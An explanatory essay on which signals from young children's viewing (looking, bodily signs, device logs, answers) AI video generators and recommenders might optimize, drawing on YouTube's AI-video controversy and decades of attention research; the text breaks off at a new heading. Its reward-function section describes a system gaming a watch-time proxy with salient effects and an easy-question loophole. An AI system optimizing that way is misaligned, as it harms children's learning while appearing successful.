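# Which attention signals from young children may generative media optimize?

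## Young viewers, attention signals and what it means to optimize for one

Generative media are pictures, sound and video that an AI system produces on request. Companies and individual creators now use them to make videos for young children (from birth to about six). The services that carry these videos record how long viewers watch, whether they replay a clip and, with a camera, whether they look at all. A signal is anything like these that a system can record about a child's response. Optimizing for a signal means changing the videos, or the choice of videos, to increase it.

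In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, a review for The New York Times, Lajka describes a clip of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" in which, four seconds in, an animated horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. A hypothetical three-year-old stops fidgeting, stares until the clip ends, within about half a minute, and taps to play it again. Afterward she can tell you nothing about horses or farms that she couldn't have told you before, and she may now believe that horses hatch. The log records two complete plays and a replay. By every number in the log the clip was a success, so a system built to raise those numbers would make more clips like it.

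### Why a young child stares

Attention means directing the eyes, ears and mind at one thing and away from others. A flash, a bang, a sudden movement or an unfamiliar shape will draw a child's eyes regardless of its meaning, and its power to do so is called salience. At other times, the child's own goals and knowledge direct her attention. A girl looking for a cat hidden in a picture keeps looking because she wants to find it, and a boy who knows that the three bears are due home watches the door. All of these children look the same from across the room because they are still, quiet and facing the screen.

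Steering attention is the harder skill, and it is still developing when children start school. The child has to hold a purpose in mind, resist whatever flashes elsewhere, and know enough about stories and the world to guess which part of the picture matters. In *Behind the Screen* (2026), a panel discussion at the Brookings Institution, Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's YouTube viewing, said that young children have "especially weak attention regulation," so whatever is flashy and new attracts them. When she shows babies in her clinic a new object, they look right at it, take it in, and then move on to something else. This habit is good for babies, who have nearly everything left to learn, but it also means that a video that keeps showing new objects can hold a child's gaze without giving her anything to follow. This is usually called attention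 capture. Salience draws the child's attention, and her interest in the content and understanding of it play little part.

Children usually look at something for more than one reason. A toddler who loves horses may stare at a six-limbed horse partly because it is a horse and partly because of the extra limbs.

Much of a video's salience comes from its formal features, meaning how it is made rather than what it is about. These features are cuts, movement, music, sound effects and pacing (how quickly shots, scenes or events change). The same lesson about the number five can be one slow shot of five ducks or twenty quick shots with a drumbeat. Content can also be salient. When Radesky analyzed several AI-generated clips for the Brookings audience, she pointed to sparkles and fast movement, which are formal features, but also to a pregnant vulture and a surprise egg, which are content whose strangeness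 may be deliberate or accidental.

Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI-animated videos for children full time, defended such clips to Lajka by saying that television and other YouTube channels for children also rely heavily on visual effects. *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, an American public-television cartoon that child-development experts often recommend, is full of songs, but they restate the theme of each story, and the show leaves long pauses for the child. Ellen Doherty of Fred Rogers Productions, which makes the show, says the pace suits a child "who does not have cinematic language yet," meaning one who hasn't learned how films tell a story. Songs and bright colors are therefore not faults in themselves, and how much harm speed does is a question for the experiments on pacing.

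The girl with the horse clip lacked comprehension, which is understanding of the content. A child shows comprehension by passing a test or by what she does. She might answer a question about the story or put pictures from it in order. Transfer requires more than comprehension, because the child must apply something she learned from a screen to real objects or a new situation. A child who counts cartoon ducks along with the narrator may only be remembering a tune, but if she goes on to count the spoons on the table, she has transferred something. Radesky's example is a child who has seen Daniel Tiger learn that grown-ups come back, and who sings his song when her own parents go out for the evening.

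Some clips give children little to understand. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told Lajka that a popular kind of AI video, in which animals dive into swimming pools, would not help children learn "either about swimming or giraffes or 'G.'" She doubts their value because the clips move too fast for children under five and usually end before any context or plot can form. This is an expert's judgment of a clip, and nobody appears to have tested children on it. Barr also noted that few studies have yet examined how short videos affect young children.

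### Three uses for one number

A signal such as watch time can serve as a target, a constraint or a diagnostic. As a target, it is what the system is built to increase, so the system makes or picks whatever keeps children watching longer. As a constraint, it is a limit the system must respect while increasing something else, such as a maximum of 20 minutes per session. As a diagnostic, it helps people find faults and never enters the system's reward. For example, a producer might see that most children stop watching at minute four, review that part, and find that the story has stopped making sense.

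In a learning system the difference comes down to the reward function, the formula that turns signals into the score the system maximizes. Two designs might read:

- reward = seconds watched
- reward = questions answered correctly, with seconds watched never above 1,200

Both systems record the same seconds. The first gains by finding a seventh sparkle that keeps the child in her seat. The second gains nothing from the sparkle unless it helps her answer, and it has to stop at 20 minutes in any case. (It has weaknesses of its own. Very easy questions would raise its score nicely.)

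The first design uses watch time as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for understanding. No instrument measures understanding directly, so every design needs some proxy, and watch time has some merit because a child who has left the room learns nothing from the video. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive on the Brookings panel, says impact requires both learning and engagement, because even the soundest lesson does nothing if no one wants to watch it. But a child can watch any amount of video without learning. Lowenstein quoted an old saying about this problem, "what gets measured gets designed for," and a system designed to maximize watch time counts a minute of viewing the same whether or not the child learns from it.

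In his account of PBS Kids, the producers used attention as a diagnostic. They set learning goals before anyone wrote a script, tested unfinished material on children and families, and changed it if the children became confused, lost interest or weren't learning what the producers intended. Lost interest was one of several clues, and people decided what it meant. But the same signal can also become a target, even when a person does the editing, if a producer checks only whether children look away and re-edits the show until none do.

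It also matters whether the system chooses videos or makes them. A recommendation system, the software that decides which video a service offers next, works from a catalog, so if it selects for watch time, the worst it can do is find the most gripping video already uploaded. A generator can make new videos, so it can make the horse hatch at second two instead of second four, add a bang, and compare how long children watch each version.

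Choosing a video means finding the *v* with the highest expected watch time *W*(*v*) in a fixed set *C*, while generating one means searching the much larger set *G* of everything the model can produce. If *G* includes *C*, the highest available *W* can only stay the same or rise. But the video with the highest *W* in *G* may teach the child more or less than the one from *C*, and the procedure doesn't measure *U*(*v*), what the child understands. When viewers' responses also change what the system generates next, they form a closed loop, and the search through *G* can continue for as long as children keep watching.

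### What young children were being offered in 2026

The fullest public review of this material was published by the New York Times in February 2026. Over several weeks, reporters played videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel in a private browser at different times of day, then scrolled through YouTube's recommendations for 15 minutes at a time. They concentrated on Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical videos, and reviewed more than 1,000 in all, checking clips by eye and with an AI detector. Lajka reports that YouTube recommended bizarre and often nonsensical AI-generated videos from channels that claimed to teach toddlers and preschoolers about the alphabet and animals. Most of the videos had incoherent narratives, none ran longer than about 30 seconds, and many had millions of views.

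People have cited one figure from the review more broadly than the evidence supports. In a single 15-minute session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus," more than 40 percent of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The session used one browser with no viewing history, so it shows that a feed can look like this, but not what share of an average child's feed is AI-generated.

The figure appeared five weeks later, without the qualification, in *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026), an open letter to the heads of Google and YouTube from Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children. The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026) reported that 135 organizations and around 100 individual experts signed the letter ("slop" means cheap, mass-produced AI content). They asked YouTube to label all AI-generated content,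 keep it off YouTube Kids (the company's separate app for children), and bar AI-generated videos aimed at children from the main site. They also asked YouTube to stop its algorithms from recommending AI-generated content to anyone under 18 and to let parents turn such content off. Finally, they called for a halt to investment in AI-made videos for children, as Google had just put $1 million into Animaj, a studio that makes them.

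The letter's signers argue that the more a video mesmerizes a child, the longer she watches, and that this time comes out of play, sleep and company. Their account of the incentive is hard to fault, but their claims of harm go beyond the evidence, and Fairplay concedes that nobody knows much of what AI content does to children. The signers also treat the clips' bizarre, plotless quality as evidence that creators are trying to hijack attention. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a horse with arms may just as well be a generator's mistake that nobody bothered to fix. The difference hardly matters for the objective, since a creator who goes by views will keep a mistake that draws them.

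YouTube's spokesperson, Boot Bullwinkle, answered that the company limits AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels," lets parents block channels, and requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. Labels for YouTube Kids were in development, but Bullwinkle gave no timeline (Gioino, 2026, *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*). In response to what the Times sent it, the company had already cut five channels off from advertising revenue and from YouTube Kids, and removed three hyperrealistic videos from the app. Rachel Franz of Fairplay called this a Band-Aid approach because it seemed to reach only the channels that got press coverage.

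In May, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced more prominent labels and automatic detection for videos whose makers disclose nothing. Both apply to photorealistic material. A label alone doesn't change how YouTube recommends a video or whether it can earn money. For animated videos, the disclosure stays in the expanded description, so the hatching horse cartoon would carry its label where a three-year-old can't read it and a parent cooking dinner won't look. Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube's Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (2026) made much the same complaint the next day.

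By mid-June YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to flag slop, according to Constantin (2026) in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. In July it made it harder for channels built on repetitive AI-generated videos to earn money but did not ban the videos, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). YouTube was still not blocking them in mid-November, when Oisin (2026) offered readers ways to see less of them in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*.

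YouTube has a written standard for children's videos that isn't about watch time. In *Best practices for kids & family content*, it promises that high-quality videos made for children rise in recommendations. The standard classes videos as low quality if they are "deceptively educational" or hard to follow, and it links the second fault to mass production and autogeneration. The horse clip would fail on both counts. But the standard includes no measure of whether a child followed the video, and a survey can't provide one for viewers who can't read the question.

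People tune most of this material slowly. Radesky told the Brookings audience about YouTubers who advise newcomers to make such videos at scale because something will trend. LA School Report (2026) found that one children's channel, Jo Jo Funland, had posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, or about 50 a day. 张 (2026) reports in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that accounts keep trying different covers, characters and images and use play counts to identify what the platform is more likely to recommend. In this feedback loop, a person reads totals from many households, and a view count doesn't distinguish a child who stared at the screen from a tablet left running on the sofa. Neither Lajka nor Fairplay describes a video that changes in response to a child's face, though generators that make video on demand make this more feasible.

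A creator reading view counts and an engineer writing a reward function both have to decide which of a young child's signals a system may try to raise. If looking, watch time and replays are the wrong ones, they also have to decide what the system should try to raise instead.

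## Listing the signals: what each one measures in a young child

A system can collect five groups of signals from a child watching a video: where she looks, what her body does, what sounds she makes, what happens on the device, and what she does on purpose, such as answering a question. The table lists the main signals in each group.

| Signal | How a system records it | How fast it arrives | What people take it to mean | What else could produce it |
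|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Looking** | | | | |
| Share of time looking | Camera or observer | Seconds | Interest | Nothing else to do in the room |
| Length of a look | Camera or observer | When the look ends | Absorption | Carry-over from earlier looking |
| Look-aways | Camera or observer | About a second | Boredom or confusion | A sibling, a noise, a dropped toy |
| Place on the screen | Eye tracker | Under a second | What the child is following | The brightest or fastest thing in the picture |
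| **Bodily signs** | | | | |
| Pupil size | Eye tracker | About a second | Mental effort | A darker picture |
| Blinking | Close camera | A minute or more | Fewer blinks, more absorption | Tiredness, dry air |
| Heart rate | Sensor on the skin | Several seconds | Slowing means sustained attention | Sitting down after running about |
| Facial expression | Camera | About a second | Pleasure or dislike | A parent pulling faces |
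| Movement | Camera or motion sensor | About a second | Restlessness | Dancing along |
| **Sound** | | | | |
| Babble and talk | Microphone | Seconds | Taking part | Talk to someone else in the room |
| Laughter | Microphone | Seconds | Enjoyment | A brother's joke |
| **Device behavior** | | | | |
| Watch time, completion | Player log | At once | Interest | An empty room, a very short clip |
| Replay, skip | Player log | At once | Liking or disliking | A stray thumb, a parent |
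| Accepting autoplay | Player log | When the next video starts | Wanting more | Nobody touched the screen |
| **Deliberate acts** | | | | |
| Answering | Touchscreen, microphone or interviewer | Seconds to weeks | Comprehension | A guess, or a hint from an adult |
| Pointing, imitating | Camera or observer | Seconds | Following the content | Copying a sibling |
| Asking for more | Microphone or parent's report | After the video | Liking | Not wanting to stop |

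### Looking

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they infer it, mostly from looking. A look starts when the child's eyes land on the screen and ends when they leave it. Daniel Anderson's *Children's Attention to Television* reports that preschoolers watching a program for their age in a room with toys or other children look at and away from the screen about 150 times an hour, and that a look lasts 13 seconds on average. That comes to about 32 minutes of looking per hour, so it is normal for a child to look away nearly half the time.

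A young child looks at the same program more when there are no toys around, and a child in a car seat with a tablet in front of her will look a lot at almost anything. Looking also depends on age. Babies under one look at a television less than 10 percent of the time that it is on and within sight, and the share rises steeply between ages one and three. One clip can therefore score higher than another just because its viewers were older.

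Anderson also reports that preschoolers tend to look up at the same moments in a program but look away at more varied times. Looking up is therefore better evidence about the program than looking away, which depends more on the particular child.

Where she looks can be more useful than whether she looks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch and Learn* tells of a skit in *The Electric Company*, a reading show from the makers of *Sesame Street*, in which two faces spoke letters that met in the middle to form a word. Eye-movement recordings showed that children were watching the faces and ignoring the letters. The producers turned the faces into silhouettes, and the children made the connection. A camera that recorded only whether they were facing the screen would have found nothing wrong with the first version. (Some researchers go further and build models that predict learning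 from the path of a child's gaze.)

### Attentional inertia

A long look may reflect what a child was watching a minute ago more than whether she likes what is on the screen now. The longer a look has lasted, the less likely she is to end it in the next second. Researchers call this attentional inertia and have found it in infants, children and adults.

*A Review of Evidence on the Role of Digital Technology* (Vedechkina and Borgonovi, 2021) reports that the chance of a child's look ending in the next second peaks about one second into the look, then falls, and levels off at around 15 seconds. Most looks end early, while a few go on for many minutes. Without this inertia, the chance would stay constant throughout a look, and an average look of 13 seconds would imply a chance of about 1 in 13 every second.

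This matters for scoring a video. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* stays at 10 percent for a child who has just looked up and at 3 percent for a child who has been watching for a minute. The first child has a 35 percent chance of watching a new ten-second scene to the end (0.9 to the tenth power), and the second has a 74 percent chance of finishing the same scene. In a feed of short clips, the fifth clip can benefit in this way from the four before it. Anderson cites a study in which adults deep in a long look were more likely to keep looking when something completely new came on, such as a commercial.

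What happens in the viewer during a long look is less clear. Anderson interprets a long look as deep engagement, because viewers become harder to distract, their heart rate is consistent with deepening attention, and they remember more of the content. According to Vedechkina and Borgonovi, other researchers think that attention spreads from the content to the screen itself, so the child keeps watching whatever comes on. Sorting may also explain part of the pattern. Restless looks end in the first few seconds, and the remaining looks come mostly from absorbed children and good scenes, so *h* would fall across the group even if it never fell for any one child.

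Even without settling this question, a tester can avoid the worst mistakes by shuffling the order of the clips and comparing only children who had been looking for about the same length of time when a scene began.

### Measuring effort with a second task

Two children can watch the screen for the same length of time while one works to follow the story and the other makes little effort. To tell them apart, researchers give each child a small second task. Lorch and Castle (1997), in *Preschool children's attention to television*, had 35 five-year-olds watch a 35-minute *Sesame Street* program and respond as quickly as they could whenever they heard a sound, called a probe. The reasoning is that a child has limited mental capacity, so if the program is using a lot of it, she has less left for the probe and responds more slowly.

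Some segments were normal, some had their scenes in the wrong order, and some had speech the children couldn't understand. While children were looking at the screen, they responded more slowly when the speech made sense, so intelligible speech engaged more of their capacity. While they were looking away, they responded equally fast during all three kinds of segment. Responses also slowed once a look had gone on for some time, but only in the normal segments.

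That last result affects how to interpret inertia. A long look went with growing effort when the program made sense, but look length didn't mean the same thing when the material was scrambled or unintelligible. An AI-generated clip with no story is closer to the unintelligible material, though the 1997 study didn't test such clips.

A slow response to a probe can also mean that the child is sleepy. The probes interrupt the show, and few two-year-olds would follow the instructions. The method also measures effort, and a child can work hard to follow a story and still misunderstand it.

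When they looked away, those five-year-olds apparently weren't following the words, since they were equally quick whether the words made sense or not. But in another experiment, which Anderson describes, children could press a button to repair a distorted soundtrack, and they did so just as quickly when looking elsewhere as when watching. Looking away therefore doesn't prove that a child has stopped attending altogether. Perhaps children monitor the sound without following what anyone is saying.

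### The body and the voice

Bodily signs appeal to engineers because the child doesn't have to do anything to produce them, but each can also change for ordinary reasons other than attention. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they widen much more when the picture darkens, so the response to a dark scene can be mistaken for mental effort. People tend to blink less when something absorbs them, but young children blink so seldom that a 30-second clip may contain one blink or none. Heart rate slows during sustained attention, but it also changes with movement, rising when the child starts dancing, for example, and measuring it well usually requires putting a sensor on the child.

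Faces are harder to read than the software's labels suggest. An absorbed toddler often has a slack, blank expression, which face-classification software may label as boredom. Movement is also ambiguous. If designers treat stillness as attention, they will count a song as a failure when it gets a child off the sofa to stamp like an elephant.

A microphone picks up the video's soundtrack along with the child's voice, and software recognizes a two-year-old's speech less accurately than an adult's. Even a clean recording doesn't show whom the child was talking to. A company that uses cameras or microphones also falls under the laws on children's biometric data, which may rule out some of these signals regardless of what they measure.

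### What the device log contains

The log is the easiest source to collect from, and companies already use it to shape children's shows. In 2022 TIME described how *CoComelon*, the nursery-rhyme cartoon, released a new episode on YouTube every Monday. Within days, a data team at its owner, Moonbug Entertainment, had worked out which elements did well, and the writers used more of those. Richard Hickey, Moonbug's head of creative, said that the YouTube audience "literally tells you whether they want to watch something or not." The show's core audience was aged one to three, so whoever was holding the tablet for them must have made many of the choices recorded in the log.

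Watch time can be a poor measure of how much a child looks at the screen. For *Television viewing at home*, Anderson, Lorch and colleagues (1986) put time-lapse cameras in the homes of 99 families with young children for ten days each. The families had 460 members, from infants to a 62-year-old, and the researchers sampled 4,672 hours of recordings. Nobody was in the room for 14.7 percent of the time that the television was on. The share of time people spent looking at the television rose steeply across the preschool years and leveled off at about 70 percent in school-age children. The researchers found no significant correlation between the time people spent with the television and the share of that time they spent looking at it.

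Hours therefore could not substitute for attention as a measure, or attention for hours. The 14.7 percent figure won't apply to tablets, which children often hold, though a tablet left running on the sofa adds to watch time in the same way.

The other entries in the log have similar problems. Completion favors short videos, because a child who always leaves after 40 seconds will complete every 30-second clip she starts. A child may replay a clip because she loves it or because the replay button was the biggest thing on the screen. Accepting autoplay requires no action, so the log has the same entry for a child who wants more, one who can't find the stop button and one who has fallen asleep.

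Jenny Radesky told the Brookings audience that her lab collects toddlers' viewing histories by asking parents to copy and paste the links to the YouTube videos their children watched. Her team then watches the videos and codes them for quality. This takes far longer than counting minutes and doesn't measure how the child responded, but it does show what the child watched.

### What a child does on purpose

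Answering, pointing and imitating measure comprehension more closely than any other signal in the table, because the child usually has to use something from the video. Sesame Workshop, the nonprofit behind *Sesame Street*, still bases its testing on them. *Formative research adaptations and innovations* (Foulds, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual session. Four or five caregivers watch a segment with their children, aged three to eight, while observers note whether the children talk to the characters, sing, dance or point. An interviewer then asks each child whether she liked the segment and what she understood, and afterward questions the caregiver.

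Adults are the main source of error here. In Mexico, where some interviews took place by telephone because of the pandemic, researchers noticed caregivers steering children toward the right answer. At in-person sessions, parents often tell their children to sit still and watch, even after researchers have said the children may do as they like, which also spoils the looking data. In Brazil, researchers visited families at home and saw more spontaneous reactions than they would expect in an unfamiliar test room. Repeated viewing is another problem, because the standard test allows only one viewing. Some of the Mexican families had watched the videos more than once before the call, as children do with any video they can replay.

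These signals are also slow. Each round of that research took five to seven weeks, while a player log arrives in seconds, so a producer on a deadline will be tempted to use the log. An on-screen question can get an answer within seconds, but nobody is there to notice if a parent whispers it to the child.

### The distractor test at *Sesame Street*

In the late 1960s the makers of *Sesame Street* needed to know which parts of an unfinished show would hold preschoolers' attention when they had other things to look at. *The Great Distractor* (Bridle, 2021) describes a test devised by their head of research, the psychologist Edward Palmer. Staff played an episode on a television beside a slide projector that showed a new color picture every seven and a half seconds. Palmer wanted each picture to be a surprise, such as a rainbow, a leaf on rippling water, or an Escher drawing. Every six and a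 half seconds, for up to an hour, observers at the side of the room noted what was holding the children's attention, which makes about 550 notes in a full hour. The score for each stretch of the show was the share of notes that recorded eyes on the show.

When the scores showed that material held children's attention only half the time, producers would change or drop it. They gave up one expensive segment, "The Man from Alphabet," because children didn't like it. Palmer said that after the third or fourth season, a segment rarely scored below 85 percent.

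The score measures how well a segment holds attention against those particular slides, and duller slides would have raised every score. The test also relies on look-aways, which vary most between children, so one child's session is weak evidence about a scene. Mielke and Bryant (1972), in *Formative Research in Attention and Appeal*, proposed a variant in which two programs ran at once and the viewer selected the soundtrack she preferred, so that the test measured her choice instead of her look-aways.

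Palmer compared the process to natural selection: "We had a mechanism to identify the fittest and decide what should survive." Deciding what survives in this way is close to using attention as a target.

Besides using the distractor, researchers tested whether children learned the show's curriculum, which had goals specific enough to check, such as recognizing a letter. Palmer (1973), in *Formative Research in the Production of Television for Children*, lists behavioral goals and tests of children's competence as parts of the working method. Researchers call such testing formative when it happens during production, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Science in Educational Media* lists whether children will understand a piece and whether they will like it among the usual questions. Ball and Bogatz (1970), outside evaluators working for the Educational Testing Service, report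 in *The First Year of Sesame Street* on 943 children tested before and after the first season. A skit that held children's attention but taught no letters could pass the distractor test without raising those scores.

### Moonbug's Distractatron

Half a century later, Moonbug was running a similar test. The New York Times described it in 2022, and *This top 10 kid's show actually hurts development* (Mohta, 2024) summarizes the method. A child watches a Moonbug show while a smaller screen nearby, the Distractatron, plays everyday scenes of about 20 seconds each, such as a man pouring coffee. Staff note each time the child looks away to the smaller screen. Children came to a London studio once a month, one at a time, and the company used the Distractatron with those over two.

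The Distractatron is, if anything, a gentler test than Palmer's. A child has to find a cartoon fairly dull to look away at a man pouring coffee, so the test catches bad lapses and misses small ones, and its scores shouldn't be compared with *Sesame Street*'s. The larger difference is that Moonbug also had YouTube's viewing data and sent scripts to educational consultants. TIME reports that the team rewrote one episode in which a boy scorned a pacifier as being "for babies," because babies watch the show. That correction was sensible, but it came from an adult reading a script, not from testing what any child had learned.

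Moonbug rejects the charge that its shows are addictive or overstimulating. In *'CoComelon' turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren't addictive* (2026), Hickey says the company makes age-appropriate videos for different times of day, from slow ones for bedtime to faster ones that get children moving. In 2023 the company hired the Center for Scholars & Storytellers, a research group at UCLA, to examine its shows. The center's director, Yalda Uhls, says her team reviewed the published research and found no evidence that such content can be addictive for preschoolers. Uhls told Variety in *Cocomelon Aims to Debunk 'Addicting' Concerns With Learning Principles* that the team also scored several pieces of Moonbug's content from zero to two on a research-based rubric, and that most got a one.

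Moonbug brought in the center, so the center's verdict isn't fully independent, though Uhls said publicly that the shows had plenty of room to improve and that several episodes modeled unsafe behavior. The finding of no evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because a literature search can't find harm or benefit that nobody has studied. In July 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics told a parent that no research had examined whether *CoComelon* is good or bad for toddlers' development.

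In June 2026 Moonbug (2026) published four learning principles that the center had written for it. Under these principles, shows should help children through real-life moments, model good relationships, encourage play and tell inclusive stories. The detailed advice includes changes that a child would see, such as cutting distracting songs and side stories when a character is learning to do something, putting the lesson into dialogue or narration as well as song, and having characters pause so that viewers can reply.

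The principles include no test of whether children learn any of this. The Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *Building Learning Principles for Preschool Video* uses the word "framework" instead of "curriculum" because a curriculum suggests fixed academic outcomes. That choice is reasonable for preschoolers, who are mostly learning to manage their feelings and deal with other people. But fixed outcomes gave *Sesame Street*'s testers something to test. The center wants learning consultants to review each show at least three times during production, which it says is not yet routine on every show. Even when it is, the consultants will be judging scripts and cuts, and the measurements from children will still be of looking and viewing.

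Such measurements can't reveal how a show holds its audience. In January the British Parliament's Culture, Media and Sport Committee (2026) heard that program makers increasingly hold children's attention with movement instead of content children can understand. A studio's Distractatron scores could stay the same or improve if it made this change.

### Where the measurements go wrong

The instruments often don't work as intended with small children. The eye-movement recorders of the 1970s required a child to sit in a barbershop-style chair with her head in a harness, and she could watch only short stretches because any movement disrupted the recording. A researcher told the Association for Psychological Science that without the harness, four- and five-year-olds would look around for their mothers. Modern trackers need no harness, but they still lose track of a child's eyes when she bounces,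 turns around or rubs them.

How an analyst handles missing readings can affect a child's attention score more than the video does. Suppose a camera takes 60 readings in a minute. In 30 of them the child is looking at the screen, in 10 she is looking away, and in 20 the software can't find her eyes. Her score is 75 percent if the analyst drops the missing readings and 50 percent if he counts them as looking away. The missing readings aren't random, since a child who is losing interest is also likely to start squirming, which makes her eyes harder to track.

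Cheap cameras add further errors. A laboratory eye tracker shines infrared light on the eye and, once calibrated for a particular child, can locate her gaze on one part of the picture. A tablet camera gives a rough estimate of whether her face is toward the screen, and if the tablet is on her lap, it may capture mostly her chin. In a dark bedroom, the video lights her face, so a bright clip could score higher than a dim one only because the software detected her eyes more often.

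Signals attributed to a young child may come from someone else. A camera may follow an older brother's face, a microphone may pick up his laugh, and he may be the one who tapped replay. The account is often a parent's, so its history can also include cooking videos the parent watched.

Errors that affect all children equally tend to shrink as more children watch, but errors that always affect the same children do not. Elizabeth Lorch, who ran the probe experiment with the five-year-olds, also tested children aged 4 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. When there were toys in the room, these children looked at the show less. But they remembered its separate events as well as other children did, and had trouble only in connecting the events into a story. A producer who relied on their looking time would have underestimated what they remembered and could not have told where they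 needed help.

Many autistic children also look and move in ways that a system built around other children's habits will misread. Some look less at faces, watch from the corner of the eye, or listen with their backs to the screen, and some rock or flap their hands when they are delighted. The system may record all of this as boredom or distress, and it will make the same mistake each time the same child watches.

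## What fast pacing, cuts and sound do to looking and learning

Even if the camera records every look accurately, a producer can increase a child's looking time without changing the lesson, by adding movement, cuts or noise. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how these formal features affect looking, and several experiments have tested whether children also learn more when the features make them look longer.

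### Which features go with looking, and at what ages

In 1976 Daniel Anderson and Levin reported on 70 children who watched *Sesame Street* in a laboratory, ten at each half-year of age from one to four. For each feature of the program, they took the share of time a child looked at the screen while the feature was present and subtracted the share while it was absent, as Schmitt (1995) explains in *Infants' visual attention to form and content features of television*. If a child looked 60 percent of the time during singing and 45 percent otherwise, singing would score plus 15.

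Other researchers repeated this kind of matching with other programs and children of other ages. The table combines Schmitt's account with Anderson and Kirkorian's review in *Media and Cognitive Development*.

| Feature | Looking | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| Lively music, singing, dancing | More | One to four, about equally |
| Children and children's voices | More | One to four, about equally |
| Animals, peculiar voices | More | Clear by ages one to two |
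| Movement | More | From about nine months, at home |
| Animation | More | No effect under three in the 1976 study; grows with age |
| Cuts | More | No effect under three in the 1976 study |
| Men and men's voices | Less | Grows with age |
| Stillness, long zooms | Less | Children generally |

Cuts did not affect how much the children under three looked. This counts against the popular idea that fast editing mesmerizes babies, which the psychologist J. L. Singer turned into a theory around 1980. He argued that each new face or setting triggers an orienting response, the reflex that turns the head toward anything sudden, and that children cannot resist it. The reflex is well established by about three months, so if he were right, babies would look at television as much as five-year-olds do, and cuts would hold their attention just as well. But one-year-olds in the 1976 study looked for only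 about 5 seconds at a time, compared with 15 seconds for four-year-olds.

Two other theories treat the child as a more active viewer. Anderson and Elizabeth Lorch proposed that children look when they expect to understand, and that they learn which features signal content meant for them. Aletha Huston and John Wright proposed that salience controls the attention of the youngest viewers, and that meaning gradually takes over as children get older.

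Young children have to learn how the shots on either side of a cut are connected. When a video cuts from the outside of a cabin to a woman in a chair with a book, an adult easily infers that she is inside the cabin. A one-year-old probably sees a cabin and then a woman, without connecting the two. Fast pacing makes this harder, since adults can identify changing images and keep track of their order at up to ten a second, while 15-month-olds can do so at only about one a second.

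Schmitt tested the theories on nine babies aged 9 to 21 months, whose families had let researchers film them near the television for seven to ten days. The babies looked more when the screen showed children, puppets, animals or movement, or when there was singing, and less when men appeared in programs for adults. Schmitt also coded cuts, but they were not among the features linked to more or less looking. The babies responded to most features much as nine children aged two to three did. Nine children per group is too few to choose between theories, and none of them was watching a 30-second clip with a cut every second. Still, babies in these studies responded more clearly to singing and animals than to editing.

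Commercials, which pack a lot of movement, music and cutting into a short time, appealed strongly to the youngest viewers. In a 1977 study that Schmitt cites, almost a fifth of parents of 18-month-olds said commercials were the "programs" their child watched most. In a 1980 laboratory study by Alwitt and colleagues, three-year-olds looked more at commercials than at the programs around them. Four-year-olds looked less at the commercials than at the programs, and the gap was wider for five-year-olds. Perhaps the older children had learned that a burst of music and quick shots didn't lead to anything they wanted.

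### What sound can do that pictures can't

A child who has turned away from the screen to play with blocks can't see a flash on it, but she can hear a bang or a silly voice. Sound is therefore the main way to get a child who isn't looking to look. Anderson and Kirkorian conclude that many formal features work by alerting inattentive viewers to a change on the screen. The child looks up and keeps watching if the change signals something entertaining that she can follow, but goes back to her blocks if it signals something dull or too hard.

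Six-month-olds look at a television more when it has both picture and sound than when it has only one. Hollenbeck and Slaby put babies of that age in a playpen in front of a television at home, with no toys, and had their mothers time how long they looked. The babies looked 49 percent of the time when a children's program had both picture and sound, 31 percent with the picture alone, and 23 percent with the sound alone. They looked 20 percent of the time at a channel showing only static.

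### Form and content come bundled

All the entries in the table are correlations, and features tend to appear with particular kinds of content. The best example is men. In a study of what children saw on television at home, men were on screen 55 percent of the time in programs for adults and 13 percent in programs for children. A child who looks away when a man appears has probably learned that men usually appear in programs she won't understand, so her looking away may not reflect a dislike of men.

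In 1987 Campbell, Wright and Huston made public service announcements with similar messages in two styles, one typical of children's programs and one typical of adults'. Anderson and Kirkorian report that children paid substantially more attention to the child-style versions, even when the message was hard for them to understand. This is strong evidence that a producer can get children to look more by changing only the style.

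Viewers may look at the hatching horse partly because it is odd, since adults look longer at a picture of an octopus on a farm than at a picture of a tractor on a farm.

### What producers put into videos for babies

By 2009 there was a large market in DVDs for babies and toddlers, many sold as educational. Goodrich, Pempek and Calvert (2009), in *Formal production features of infant and toddler DVDs*, coded the features of 59 DVDs made for children under three. They found high concentrations of salient features, such as rapid pacing and cuts. Reflective features, such as singing, rhyming, zooms and moderate action, which give a child a chance to go over the content again, were relatively rare. The DVDs used speech only 24 percent of the time and didn't feature child speakers more than adults, though children slightly older than this audience look more when a child is talking.

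Goodrich and colleagues counted features in the DVDs but did not show the videos to children, so their claim that such material is probably very hard for toddlers to understand relies on earlier research. The count does show that most producers filled their videos with features known to attract attention, although the characters mostly moved gently.

Goodrich and colleagues count zooms as reflective because a slow zoom toward a ladybug, for example, gives a toddler time to find the ladybug and think about it. But long zooms are also one of the few features consistently associated with less looking. An editor or system that cut whatever lost looks would soon eliminate long zooms. It would keep reflective features only if they also held children's attention, as singing does.

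### Toy monsters on a moving background

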